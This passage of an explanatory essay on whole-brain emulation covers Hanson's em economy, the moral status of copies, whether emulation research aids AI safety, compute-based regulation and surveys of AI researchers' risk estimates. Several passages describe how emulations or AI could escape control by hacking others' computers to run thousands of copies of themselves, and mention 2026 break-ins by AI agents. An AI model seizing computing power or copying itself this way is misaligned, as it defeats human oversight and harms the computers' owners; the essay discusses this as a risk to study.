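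Economists often answer fears about automation by appealing to comparative advantage, but that argument depends on the machines' time being scarce. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Similarly, people might keep some jobs because the machines' time was worth more in other work. But if anyone can add another copy for 11 cents an hour, nobody has to pay a person much more than that for the same work. People could still earn more in manual jobs, at least until robots became cheap, and in jobs that customers want a human being to do, such as priest or live singer.

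### Objections to Hanson

Hanson expected brain emulations to come before other human-level AI. He judged that AI research, at its past pace, would need another two to four centuries. The AI of 2026 makes that order hard to defend. If other AI comes first, few employers will need emulations for jobs such as accounting.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued that people would be more likely to treat ems as slaves and would copy the most docile workers. Slavery might change an em's budget very little, since wages would already be close to running costs, but it would still matter a great deal to the em, which could not quit, refuse an order or save.

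Hanson's optimism about humans depends on ems respecting human property. He compares humans in an em economy to today's retired people, whom younger workers could rob but don't, partly because the same laws protect the workers' own savings. But retired people vote, and workers expect to be old one day, while no em expects to become a retired human. To an em that ran a thousand times faster than a person, a property law that lasted one calendar year would seem a thousand years old, and few human laws have lasted that long.

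The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in 2016, doubted that ems would stay as human as Hanson supposes. An employer who could edit a worker's mind might remove her love of music because it wasted time, and later everything else that was unprofitable. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that this might end in "a Disneyland without children", an economy of technological marvels with nobody conscious left to enjoy them.

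### Who would share the gains

An economy of cheap copies could easily support everyone. If it produced ten times as much as today's, and governments taxed a tenth of that and paid it out equally, each person would receive as much as today's average income. The difficulty would be getting the copies' owners to pay. Workers have influence today because they can strike and because governments need their taxes, but that influence would shrink once copies did the work. People who want a share would probably have to secure it in law before their labour lost its value.

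Many experts worry about this kind of problem with AI in general. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers, who most often raised the concentration of power and the prospect of companies speeding up AI progress in secret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Late in 2025, its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if people carried on as usual.

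IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent for each of five risks, even assuming cost-effective countermeasures. One was power centralization, and another was inequality and unemployment combined. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these figures are weak evidence of whether people would survive.

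Cheap hardware would spread the gains more widely, since millions of people could own a machine that ran on a gaming PC. The gains would still be uneven, because someone who owned a million PCs would have a million times as many workers as someone who owned one.

Emulation could also create inequality among people who choose to have their brains copied. Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer emulations that vary in accuracy, and they worry that only the wealthy could afford the best. They think competition might lower prices, and they recommend legal and ethical standards with a minimum set of tests.

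### Whether the copies would count morally

An emulation of the physicist would have a stronger claim to moral concern than a chatbot that talked just as well. A chatbot that says it is in pain may only be reproducing what people write about pain, whereas the emulation would say so because of a working copy of the circuits that would make the physicist say it. If Chalmers is right that systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences, the emulation would feel what she would feel. It would also have her memories, plans and friends. Linssen and Koene think such an emulation would be a person, with a potential claim to human rights.

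If Seth's biological naturalism is right, the emulation feels nothing, but no accepted test can show whether an emulation has feelings. Anders Sandberg, in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. Researchers who do this might waste some effort if the emulation feels nothing, but wrongly assuming that it feels nothing might lead them to torture someone. He points out that they could give an emulated laboratory animal a perfect virtual painkiller with no side effects.

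Sandberg's rule would be inconvenient for some of the research that advocates of emulation want to do. The more closely an emulated brain with depression resembles a patient's brain, the more useful it is for testing treatments, and the more likely it is to suffer as the patient does. Following the rule would also be expensive if there were billions of copies, because the computers and electricity needed to run them could serve people instead.

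Whether a brain-like AGI could suffer is harder to judge. Some of its rewards might be negative, but a negative reward in a program is not necessarily painful. The case that it can suffer would be stronger if its designers had copied more of the brain's drives. Giving a machine human sympathy and a desire for approval might therefore make it safer for people but also give them more reason to worry about its welfare.

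Ordinary computer operations, such as pausing a program or deleting a copy, would become moral decisions. An emulation experiences nothing while it is paused, so an hour's pause is like dreamless sleep, but during a pause of thirty years it could lose everyone it knew. If a technician deletes a copy an hour after making it while the original keeps running, only an hour of memories is lost. Deleting a copy that has lived its own life for twenty years looks much more like killing.

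Hanson imagines ems that routinely make short-lived copies of themselves to do one task. Suppose that an em makes 1,000 copies for an eight-hour day and keeps only one. Together they live through

1,000 × 8 hours = 8,000 hours,

or about eleven months, and almost all of it is then lost. Hanson suggests that ems would see this as forgetting a day's work, not as dying. Perhaps they would, since an em that saw it as death would refuse the job and employers would copy someone else. But this would only show that employers had selected ems that could tolerate it, and it would leave open whether the practice was wrong. A fault could cause just as much experience by accident. If it left one copy in distress overnight at a thousand times human speed, the copy would suffer for the same eleven months.

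Errors in the scan could harm someone too. Linssen and Koene cite a map of a fruit fly larva's brain. Manual checks suggested that some synapses were missing from it. In a human emulation, such omissions could erase or distort memories. The first human emulations might wake up confused and frightened, and their builders would be tempted to delete them and try again.

Voting would need new rules as well. If every emulation had a vote, a candidate could copy herself a million times before an election and win, but if none could vote, a country might contain millions of people with no say in its laws. People might also want to delete a dangerous copy that had a right to live. They could instead pause it and store the file, and perhaps run it again when they knew how to do so safely.

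### Whether people should take this route

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that research aimed at emulation might first produce "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person.

Some opponents conclude that emulation research does more harm than good. They agree that a finished emulation of a decent person would be valuable, since it might help people control other AI. But a project could work out how the cortex changes its connections long before it understood how hormones and sleep shape learning over weeks, and an AI company could use the first discovery at once. These opponents therefore think that almost any progress short of a complete emulation makes the world more dangerous. A single secret project could try to do all the work before releasing anything, but it would have to prevent leaks for many years.

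This argument is strong for research on the cortex's learning rule, which could be enough to build a brain-like AGI. It is weaker for wiring maps, which do not show how connections change with experience. The harm would be small if AI companies kept making most of their progress with their own methods, or if someone else found the learning rule first.

Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg take a more favourable view in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013). They argue that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If fast computers already existed, the first emulation could be copied into millions of fast ones almost at once. They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. This is close to Byrnes's preference for maps over learning algorithms.

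Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the risks of brain emulation depend heavily on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, emulations have to pay for the processing they use, and Eckersley and Sandberg consider the technology comparatively safe. If hackers can easily steal computing power, an emulation could run thousands of copies of itself on other people's machines, and the technology could destabilize relations between countries. They tentatively favour open research and open-source programs, on the assumption that computers can be made secure. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are a reason to doubt that assumption. Openness also gives the makers of brain-like AGI the parts of this work that opponents of emulation want to keep from them.

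Even a successful emulation would not remove the later risk from other AI. Bostrom points out that society would then go through two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to machines that are not copies of anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to advanced AI carries a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Emulation carries a 10 per cent chance of its own, but emulated experts then cut the later risk to 15 per cent. The total is

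1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 23.5 per cent,

which is an improvement. If the experts cut the later risk only to 25 per cent, the total is 32.5 per cent, and people would have been safer without emulation.

The emulated experts would also have to be ready in time. Asimov Press expects a human emulation in the next few decades, while Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI could take as little as five years, and LLMs might reach AGI sooner. Advanced AI could speed up emulation research, but chemicals would still need time to soak into brain tissue, and laboratory-grown neurons would need time to mature. Sceptics estimate that the whole process would take at least six months after superintelligence arrived if everything went well, and more likely over a year. One emulation would also need 12,500 H100 chips, enough to run about a thousand copies of an LLM at a dozen chips each.

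Emulation would be more likely to help if governments banned other advanced AI until emulations were ready. Without such a ban, understanding the brain and treating its diseases are better reasons to fund emulation research than AI safety is.

### Regulation when hardware is cheap

Regulators often use training computation to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a human lifetime of experience takes 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of that threshold, and Byrnes's guess of one gaming processor implies far less. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but its officials would have to know about them.

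In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that once someone has developed the new method, tens of thousands of people and organizations around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. He thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where all the giant data centres were and what they were running. Preventing the discovery would be even harder, because it may come from researchers who test small programs and publish the results. He considers a ban on such research too unlikely to be worth discussing.

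Byrnes also worries that campaigns against LLMs might help the researchers he considers most dangerous. People trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful often describe their work as making AI more robust or controllable, so they can present themselves as the campaigners' allies. He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken. He still supports public education about the risks, partly because it could encourage more safety research.

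Supporters of a slower takeoff can answer that regulators would have some warning. If early versions needed large clusters, governments might have a year or more to inspect them and restrict publication of the method before the method could run on a gaming card. Governments would have to recognize the danger quickly, since a year is very little time to negotiate a treaty.

Even then, someone who wanted to run a million copies would need a million gaming cards or a very large data centre, which inspectors could find. Governments could also track chip sales and make companies pay for the harm their machines caused. These measures would limit large businesses but might miss a small group with one machine. If that machine could break into other people's computers, it could use their chips instead of buying more.

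### What AI researchers expect

The main surveys of expert opinion ask about AI in general, not about machines based on the brain. One of the largest comes from the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It published the latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them.

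In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from 2023, and Portfolio describes the 2024 question in the same terms. The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, and the mean from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The question covers more than extinction, so a world in which people lived well but had permanently lost control might count.

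The researchers disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. But when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, so about half of them agreed that the risk was far from negligible. Hanania therefore goes a little too far in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* when he concludes from these first two figures that the field can't agree on anything.

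They were split on which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34 per cent choosing a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. About 70 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about growing inequality, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

Small changes of wording can greatly affect such answers. The researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. People who build AI also have no proven skill at predicting its effects on society. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

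SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. But Palisade Research, the non-profit that conducted the interviews, found the interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

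The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers more directly about benefits between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad. Malicious use by people was chosen as the main danger of the next ten years by 37.9 per cent, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Another 28.2 per cent chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, which ranked ahead of machines pursuing the wrong goals. With 103 respondents, each percentage could be off by up to about ten points even if the sample was random.
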